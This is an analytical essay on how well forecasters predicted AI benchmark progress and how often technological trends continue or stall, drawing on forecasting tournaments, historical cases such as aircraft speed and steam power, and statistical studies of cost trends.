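In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. They were not equally accurate about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests:

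| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than there was. The three results probably favor the experts by a Bayes factor of about 3. The factor would be about 17 if the results were independent, but a better language model tends to raise all three scores at once, so they amount to little more than one result.

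The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first results, from 339 experts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table combines these comparisons with the Institute's reports.

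| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
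| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's, and it was still more than three years too slow.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level the median expert had expected for 2030. A commenter there points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Each problem moves the score by almost 7 points, so the test measures progress only roughly. Todd gives a higher score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast was too low by either score.

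The time horizon forecasts help explain the error. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. To reach the experts' 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have had to double about every seven months, which is the average pace since 2019 but slower than the pace since 2024. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would reach almost 8 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed.

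Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent speedup would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is usually a sensible way to treat a short run of unusual data, and it would have worked well had the speedup been a fluke. Todd also blames a habit of thinking in percentage points. When a score is growing exponentially, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so people who expect another two-point rise will guess far too low.

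Underestimating AI was not inevitable. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most tests:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
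| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were too low on cybersecurity, much too low on revenue, and too high on software repairs. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. Someone who responded to the skeptics' errors by raising every AI forecast would have done worse than these forecasters on several questions.

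AI has also been catching up with the forecasters themselves. In another round of LEAP, the median dates for AI to beat a baseline set by superforecasters ranged from 2028 to 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports this and withdraws de Neufville's view, published a year earlier, that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. The panel's dates have not yet failed, because they were for AI to beat the baseline rather than match it.

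### What AI researchers expected

The forecasts in the first survey of AI researchers held up well. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their median answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later. The researchers had correctly predicted the year when AI could write a high-school history essay.

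Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. Nine milestones came earlier than the median answer, and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached three of the milestones before the survey, including playing poker at championship level, which the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five more that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

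Alexander suspects that many researchers had no real model of progress and gave whatever wait sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date slipped by three years, much as the dates for fusion power used to. If he is right, the first survey succeeded partly by luck, because progress happened to match the wait that researchers usually give. The even score also left out milestones whose forecast dates were still far off. One of these was proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, which the median researcher expected by 2066 in the first survey and by 2037 in the second.

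The largest error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers took part in another survey in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. A foundation offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems in 2000. Williams reports that AI systems produced a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

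Forecasters who answered later did better, but not by much. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd estimated 7 percent by the end of 2027. This miss alone would not discredit the panel. The panel's other misses in the same direction make it more worrying, although most of them stem from the same improvement in reasoning models.

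Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the advance in mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

### Where caution held

The cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports none. In 2023 Altman said that jobs were "definitely going to go away." In May 2026 he told an audience in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact.

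Optimists have also repeatedly predicted advances too early. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists 20 forecasts whose deadlines have passed and grades all of them as wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. Because the site sets out to collect failures, its list can show that optimists are sometimes badly wrong but can't show how often.

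AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tries to grade successes too. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts and found four wrong, including Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 2.3 percent chance. Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate. Todd's rule of thumb is that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it will take between six and 18 months.

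The most serious recent challenge to the optimists concerns how AI progress is measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on tests with data that OpenAI and Google released about how AI performs in their own employees' work. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon implied by test scores was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, for the same models. For the best models on September 1, the test-based estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

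Naam's explanation is similar to Marcus's. Testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. The gap also widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the test-based projections.

The ratios depend on some debatable choices. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from an index that combines many tests, not a METR measurement, and such a conversion can go wrong at levels METR has not tested directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If no one could do a fifth of what employees asked for, even a perfect system would only just reach 80 percent. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. But only very large errors would close a gap this wide, and Naam is probably right that forecasters should stop treating test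 horizons as a description of ordinary work.

Results on paid work are better for the optimists. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. This counts against Marcus's expectation that reasoning models would do poorly outside mathematics and programming. However, freelance projects are better defined than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for.

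In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. METR based that rate on well-specified tasks, so the finding is consistent with Naam's. Outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic had METR remove much of the strongest evidence from the published version.

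### Slow forecasts and stall forecasts

The panel results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they are not examples of failed stall forecasts. An expert who thought in April 2026 that the time horizon would more than double by December was predicting rapid growth. The faster result shows that the growth rate was higher than the expert thought. It is much weaker evidence of how long that rate can last, since growth can be fast shortly before it ends. Clock speeds, for example, were doubling nearly every 18 months shortly before the doubling stopped.

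Genuine forecasts of a stall are fewer than optimists suggest. Marcus wrote several of them, and most had no date. The warnings of late 2024 drew on the same few reports, so they count as roughly one test. Under Gott's formula, the progress that began in 2012 and has lasted 14 years has a 58 percent chance of lasting ten more. If the count starts with the first reasoning models, two years ago, the chance is 17 percent. Neither figure is reliable, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on whether reasoning models continued an old trend or began a new one.

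Developers overcame real obstacles. They got past the cost limit Pesenti described by spending more, and past the shortage of data by having models reason for longer. But each increase in spending leaves less room for the next. A thousandfold increase took companies from experiments costing $100,000 to ones costing $100 million, and another would take them to $100 billion.

The recent acceleration also makes it easier for a forecast of a stall to count as correct. If the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, its growth rate would have fallen by about half. A skeptic who had predicted a stall in 2026 could then reasonably claim to have been right, even though AI would be improving at the pace that most of the experts on the panel had expected.

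## Which predictions and which trends are remembered

A run of failed predictions that a trend will stall ends when the trend does stall, because some skeptic is then right. People who look for long runs will therefore find them only among trends that have lasted, and they would find plenty even if past growth were no guide to the future.

### Survivorship among trends

Suppose there are 1,000 trends, each with a 10 percent chance of stalling every year. Each year, every surviving trend has one skeptic who predicts that it will stall within twelve months. After 20 years, about 122 trends remain (1,000 × 0.9²⁰), and for each of them 20 predictions in a row have failed. The rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1 in 22 chance (4.5 percent) of being right. The true chance is still 10 percent, and only about 42 of the 122 trends will last another ten years.

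The full record of the skeptics looks quite different from the part that the survivors supply:

| Forecasts about | Number of forecasts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 122 trends that lasted | 2,440 | 0 | 0% |
| The 878 trends that stalled | 6,340 | 878 | 14% |
| All 1,000 trends | 8,780 | 878 | 10% |

If some trends are more likely to stall than others, a long streak is evidence that a trend will continue, but a forecaster can't tell how strong that evidence is without looking at the trends that stalled.

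Some exponential trends that ended once looked as dependable as Moore's law. The United States had 37 kilometers of railroad track in 1830, according to The Technium, and the network then grew exponentially for about 60 years. Someone in 1890 who expected it to keep doubling every decade would have predicted hundreds of millions of kilometers a century later. Americans stopped at fewer than 400,000 and turned to highways and airports. In 1975 Gordon Moore extrapolated the size of silicon wafers to show how ridiculous extrapolation could be. The trend implied wafers almost two meters across by 2000, but they reached only 30 centimeters. The number of pixels in digital cameras also grew exponentially for about a decade, until buyers decided they had enough.

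As with the stall in clock speeds, anyone who predicted these stalls was right, so there is no long list of failed predictions to quote. Few people now remember who made the correct ones.

### The Air Force's speed curve

The history of aircraft speed includes a famous success for trend-followers and a failure they mention less often. Kevin Kelly describes the success in The Technium, drawing on Damien Broderick's *The Spike*. In 1953 the US Air Force wanted to know what kinds of planes to pay for, so its Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers. The record had risen from 6.8 kilometers an hour in 1903 to 60 in 1905, 1,000 in 1947 and 1,215 by the end of 1953. Extending the curve implied that machines would reach orbital speed within four years and could go to the Moon soon afterward.

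The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Broderick notes that the landing came almost a third of a century earlier than the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had expected.

Kelly's own figures make the story hard to accept as it stands. Reaching orbit takes a speed of about 28,000 kilometers an hour, 23 times the 1953 record. At the average growth rate since 1905, about 6.5 percent a year, aircraft would have reached that speed in about 2003. Only a curve whose growth rate was rising steeply could have pointed to 1957. If speeds had kept growing at the rate needed to go from the 1953 record to orbital speed by 1957, they would have passed the speed of light in about 1971. Rockets were already faster than planes, so a chart that included them would have come closer, but somebody had to decide that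 the two belonged on the same curve.

Colonel William O. Davis published a chart of this kind in the journal of Air University (1960). It covered about a hundred years of speed records for various kinds of transport. Davis found that each kind improved by a roughly constant percentage a year while engineers were actively developing it, and that the growth rate of the overall record kept rising as new kinds appeared. But Davis was writing more than two years after Sputnik and already knew the outcome, so the chart can't show what anyone would have predicted in 1953.

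Kelly also exaggerates when he writes that a curve on paper was the only sign that spaceflight was close. In 1948 a group of civilian scientists told the Defense Department that a satellite was clearly feasible, but recommended waiting because its uses did not yet seem to justify the cost. *The Space Shuttle Decision* recounts how the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun convinced a journalist from *Collier's* that piloted spaceflight was imminent, and the magazine ran a series on it from 1952 to 1954. Von Braun had reasons that other engineers could check, which a curve does not provide.

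There were real skeptics too. In 1953 Hugh Dryden, who directed the government's aeronautics research, wrote that he was "reasonably sure" nobody would travel to the Moon in his lifetime. Within ten years he was helping to run the program to land people there. He died in 1965, so his forecast came true, but a collector of foolish predictions could easily quote it and leave that out.

The story also works only if it ends in 1969. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised more than two and a half times as fast as the DC-3 of 1935. If that growth had continued, airliners would now fly more than 15 times as fast as the 707. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* puts the fastest ordinary airliners at about 570 miles an hour and reports that such speeds had not changed much in 45 years. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the aeronautics professor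 Mark Drela says the airliners of 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots, slightly slower than the 707's 525.

Drela's main explanation is fuel efficiency. Newer engines send up to 93 percent of their air around the turbine instead of through it, which saves fuel but works best at lower speeds. A slower plane can also have less swept-back wings, which make it lighter and cheaper.

Concorde, the British and French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, was the main exception. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6 percent of its weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. In 1959 a British government committee estimated a market for 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

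The airlines' experience counts against Davis's conclusion from the speed records that money and effort made little difference to the rate of progress. Engineers built a faster airliner, but few passengers would pay what it cost to fly. A skeptic who predicted in 1960 that ordinary air travel would get no faster would have been right for more than 60 years, but that prediction makes a less memorable story than the 1953 curve.

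### Steam power

Technologies can also work for a very long time before they stop. Brooks drew hope for fusion from the history of steam power, but also uses that history to warn, "Things work until they don't." From 1712, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. More than 50 years later, a much more efficient design let factories run machines without a river or horses. Steam then powered riverboats and trains, and by about 1838 it powered ships that could carry enough coal to cross an ocean at a profit. The steam turbine of 1884 let people burn coal in one place and use the power in another.

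For almost two centuries, then, people kept finding important new uses for steam. In 1890 Gott's formula would have given that run a 95 percent chance of lasting another ten years. Brooks dates the end of the run to about 1900. Steam was no use for airplanes, and steam cars lost to gasoline cars. Yet steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fuel, so someone who predicted in 1890 that steam was coming to an end would have been right about new uses but wrong about the amount of power it supplied.

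People abandoned the steam car, for example, before a streak of failed predictions about it could build up. Someone who correctly doubted steam would not belong in a collection of foolish remarks about the automobile. Electric cars lost out too, and people who dismissed them were right for most of a century, until better batteries brought the cars back. Brooks thinks the neural networks behind today's AI may also run out of new uses someday, but he does not claim to know when.

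### Choosing quotations

A collection of failed predictions can mislead readers even when every quotation is accurate, because the collector chooses which predictions to include. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on coffee parodies the argument that AI must be safe because coffee was. In the parody, AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

Alexander considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee example may be meant to remind readers of many other false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games. But readers can also remember dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline.

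He then asks how much a single example should count when an advocate picked it. Suppose a hundred factors matter about equally in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and someone who wants to show that Russia will win points out that it has good tanks. Even the weaker side will be ahead on some of the hundred, and its advocate will find one of them, so a neutral listener learns almost nothing from hearing about the tanks. The fact would deserve a little more weight if it had been chosen at random from the hundred.

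How much a list of failed predictions tells a reader can depend heavily on how the list was compiled. Suppose skeptics have made thousands of forecasts, and a reader wants to know whether 90 percent or only 50 percent of them failed. If the reader draws ten at random and all ten failed, the Bayes factor in favor of 90 percent is more than 350 (0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.5¹⁰). If an optimist went looking for ten failures, the Bayes factor is about 1, because there were hundreds to find at either rate.

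Alexander admits he once liked a similar argument. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to cause one. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible, but one expert's mistake proves very little.

An advocate's list is less persuasive when opponents can produce a rival list, as they have here. In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 reviews the warnings that optimists like to mock and argues that many came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people value memorization less, and divorce became more common after governments made it easier. algon33 concedes that the warnings were often vague and that most of these changes were worth having anyway. Some of the essay's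 claims need more support. For example, algon33 gives no data for the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

Coffee is on both lists. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to fears of coffee, which he considers needless. But one of the old fears was that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and both Alexander and algon33 point out that revolutionaries did organize in them. Whether the warning counts as a failed prediction depends on whether it was about coffee itself or the people drinking it.

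A reader of algon33's essay replied that picking out successful warnings is no better than picking out failed ones, and that only an unbiased collection could show whether people tend to exaggerate new dangers. This is right. The essay refutes the claim that such warnings are always wrong, but it can't show how often they are right. Another reader noted that its examples are mostly about social change, which makes them a poor guide to forecasts of mass death. Readers also disagreed about the Y2K bug, a flaw in how older computers stored dates. Some counted it as a false alarm, while others thought the warnings had led programmers to fix it in time.

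Ben Landau-Taylor makes the opposite selection in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which describes a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilization, from poison gas and radioactive fallout to overpopulation and pollution. None has come true. But survivorship bias affects this list too, which could hardly include a correct prediction because few people would be writing magazine essays after a real collapse. The treatment of pollution is also debatable, since Landau-Taylor explains that rich countries solved much of the problem by requiring industry to clean up, which is what many of the people giving the warnings had wanted.

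The essay is more useful on how predictions change as they spread. Researchers describe something that could happen and state their assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists then retell it as something that will happen soon. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. If that is right, the best-remembered version of a forecast is often the one most likely to fail. For example, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. A note added later explains this, because readers had taken the title as the forecast. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, whatever happened to the earlier ones.

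### A fairer sample

To avoid choosing either trends or quotations for their outcomes, a researcher would have to settle the rules before looking at what happened. One way to do it would be as follows:

1. Take the trends from a reference book that is older than the forecasts, such as a statistical yearbook from 1970. Include every technology in it that had improved by at least 5 percent a year for the previous 20 years.
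2. Name the sources in advance, perhaps three trade journals and two newspapers, and collect every forecast they printed about those trends, whether skeptical or optimistic.
3. Fix the period, for example forecasts published from 1970 to 1990, with each one followed for 20 years.
4. Define a stall, such as ten years of growth at less than half the earlier rate. Decide how to treat warnings, forecasts without dates, and forecasts that repeat one another.
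5. Have people who have not seen the later data decide what each forecast predicted, and only then look up the results.

The compilers of the 45 publications on fusion did part of this by searching for set phrases instead of choosing forecasts they already knew.

The researcher should also record trends that nobody doubted, because a list of failed predictions doesn't show whether skeptics did better than the base rate. Suppose 30 percent of the trends in the yearbook stalled within ten years. If the trends that skeptics singled out also stalled 30 percent of the time, the skeptics' forecasts added nothing to the base rate. If 45 percent of those trends stalled, a skeptical forecast would be evidence for a stall, with a Bayes factor of about 1.9, even though most of the skeptics were wrong.

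A yearbook would still leave out technologies that people abandoned before anyone kept statistics on them. This omission matters little if the question is about trends that have already lasted 20 years, as it usually is when someone cites a streak. But if one trend prompted the study, the researcher should leave it out of the sample, because its survival was the reason for asking.

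## How often technological trends continue

Several research groups have come closer to a fair sample of trends by collecting price records for dozens of technologies and testing how well past rates of improvement predicted later ones. Their results don't depend on whether anyone had forecast a stall.

The costs of different technologies change at very different rates, even when the technologies compete with each other. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

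### Testing trends on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting, also called backtesting. They chose a past date, fitted a formula to the data before it, and compared the formula's forecasts with what happened next. Their data covered 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of costs and production for each.

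"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress," a 2013 paper, compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplanes, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison.

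Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond went on to model the errors themselves. They treated cost as a *random walk with drift*:

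change in log cost each year = drift + random shock

The drift is the technology's average rate of improvement. A shock is permanent, so after a bad year the cost does not return to its old trend line. The next forecast starts from wherever the cost has ended up. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

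where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong and repeating that mistake every year. With five past changes to learn from, the brackets come to 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts, each up to 20 years ahead and based on only the five latest yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for the larger errors, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. A carryover of 0.63 fitted best, although estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The higher figure may therefore compensate for something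 the model omits, such as changes in the drift.

The tests support the assumption behind extrapolation that a technology's past rate of improvement is a useful guide to its future rate. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic.

### The chance of a slow decade

The same model can estimate how likely a trend is to falter. For solar modules in 2013, the calculation goes as follows:

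1. The log of the cost had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over 33 yearly changes. The forecast for the next ten years is therefore a fall of 1.0, which takes the price from $0.82 per watt to $0.30.
2. At half the past rate, the fall would be only 0.5, and the price would be $0.50.
3. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15. Over ten years, including the carryover, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.73.
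4. A fall of 0.5 is therefore 0.69 standard deviations short of the forecast (0.5/0.73). The chance of doing that badly or worse is about 25 percent.

Without the carryover, the answer would be 18 percent. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of solar modules in 2023 at about $0.26 per watt, slightly below the forecast.

Using the figures that Farmer and Lafond list for other technologies, the same calculation gives very different answers:

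| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Chance of less than half that rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.5% |
| Memory chips | 37 | 36% | 11% |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 4% | 22% |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 25% |
| Aluminum | 40 | 2% | 40% |

The transistor figure looks much too low. At half the past rate, transistors would get about 22 percent cheaper each year, but Chris Mack's estimates imply that they were getting only about 17 percent cheaper each year in the decade before 2015. Mack was estimating manufacturing costs, which may not match the earlier series exactly, and one surprise does not refute a model. But this model is prone to such surprises because its drift never changes, so a slow decade can come only from bad luck. If a trend has been fast and steady, the model gives a large slowdown almost no probability, even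 when engineers can see a physical limit ahead.

### What the samples leave out

Both groups used whatever data they could find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which excludes technologies that people abandoned early.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and dropped 13 because their improvement was not statistically significant. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and gas pipelines. It was reasonable to leave out products that had never improved, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each whole series. They would have dropped a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, along with the bad forecasts that someone would have made while it was getting cheaper. A fairer rule would require improvement only in the years before each forecast.

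Chemicals and metals also make up 39 of the remaining 53 series. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, the year before an oil crisis drove up the price of the industry's raw materials. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the technologies at random made little difference to the results, but this can't show how including the missing failures would have changed them. A slow decade is therefore probably more likely than their model suggests, at least for a trend someone picks because it has been doing well.

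### Slowdowns with a known cause

Wright's law suggests that cost trends may slow when production grows more slowly. In the data that Nagy and colleagues collected, production nearly always grew exponentially. Wright's law then predicts a fixed percentage fall in cost each year, as Moore's law does, so the two are hard to distinguish. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found the same thing with 51 products and technologies.

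The two laws give different forecasts once production growth slows. Suppose every doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20 percent. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. If it doubles every six years, the cost falls by less than 4 percent a year. The slower decline would look like a stall on a chart of cost over time, although manufacturers would be learning as much from each doubling as before.

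Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extrapolating the yearly cost trend gives a solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible assumptions about slower growth, gives $12 to $15.

For wind, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a more serious slowdown. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen on average in almost three decades. If each started at $50, the total would fall by 2 percent in the first year. After 30 years, the turbines would cost $15, the other costs would still be $50, and the total would be falling by less than 1 percent a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the global average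 cost of wind power to fall to about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35.

This skeptical forecast comes from researchers who usually defend extrapolation. It is unusually easy to check because it includes a measure, a date and a reason. It also depends on the extrapolation that the costs that have been flat will stay flat. If wind developers find a much cheaper way to install turbines, the forecast will fail.

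### Plateaus and jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 11 long records of performance in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The records include the fuel efficiency of tractors and the length of the longest bridge. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. That is 18 stops in about 460 years of progress, or 3.9 percent a year. At that rate, a trend has about a one in three chance of stopping within ten years.

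The figure is rough because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and counted two marked slowdowns as plateaus. A record such as the tallest structure can also stand for decades because nobody wants to pay for a taller one, while ordinary construction improves.

Most of the plateaus ended. The eleven records contain 23 periods of progress, so progress must have resumed about a dozen times. The record for the longest bridge span, for example, barely changed for 45 years after 1937 and then began to rise again. On these figures, a skeptic who predicts that a trend will stop within ten years has a reasonable chance of being right, but one who predicts that it will stop for good is more likely to be wrong.

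Other studies have also found that technologies advance in steps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites Sood and Tellis's 2005 study of 14 technologies, whose performance rose in bursts separated by periods of little improvement. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), Yin and Wang report a similar pattern in nine fields, including drug research, AI and Formula 1 racing.

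Even very fast progress can be followed by a plateau. After the invention of the laser, the brightest artificial light became ten billion times as intense in 16 years, then got no brighter for 19 years. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose sharply in 1986 and 1987, then stayed the same for 27 years.

Trends can also leap ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. By this measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced the speed of messages across the ocean by about 2,000 years. Of 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one leap of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. AI Impacts treats this figure as an upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain leaps.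 *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a looser definition and found big leaps in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies (24 percent).

Those percentages cover the whole history of each trend, which was often centuries. In the AI Impacts study, large, clear leaps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend, compared with about one plateau for every 26 years of progress. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but a ten-year extrapolation is probably more likely to fail because progress stalls than because a century's progress arrives at once.

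*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the AI Impacts data to argue that large leaps are especially rare in fields that already attract a lot of money and effort. Researchers in such fields divide the work into many smaller problems. If overall progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Similarly, making turbines cheaper lowers the cost of a wind farm by less and less if nothing else gets cheaper.

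### Which way forecasters err

Forecasts of technology have been wrong in both directions. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the breakthrough forecasts in MIT's *Technology Review* to be poor. A magazine that lists coming breakthroughs will mostly err toward optimism, because it makes no prediction about the technologies it leaves out. The paper suggests that forecasters would do better to watch technologies that are already improving rapidly, such as electronic components.

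The best-known errors in the other direction are the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Alexander describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares the projections in successive editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. The agency repeatedly projected that growth in new installations would level off, and each time it continued at about the old rate.

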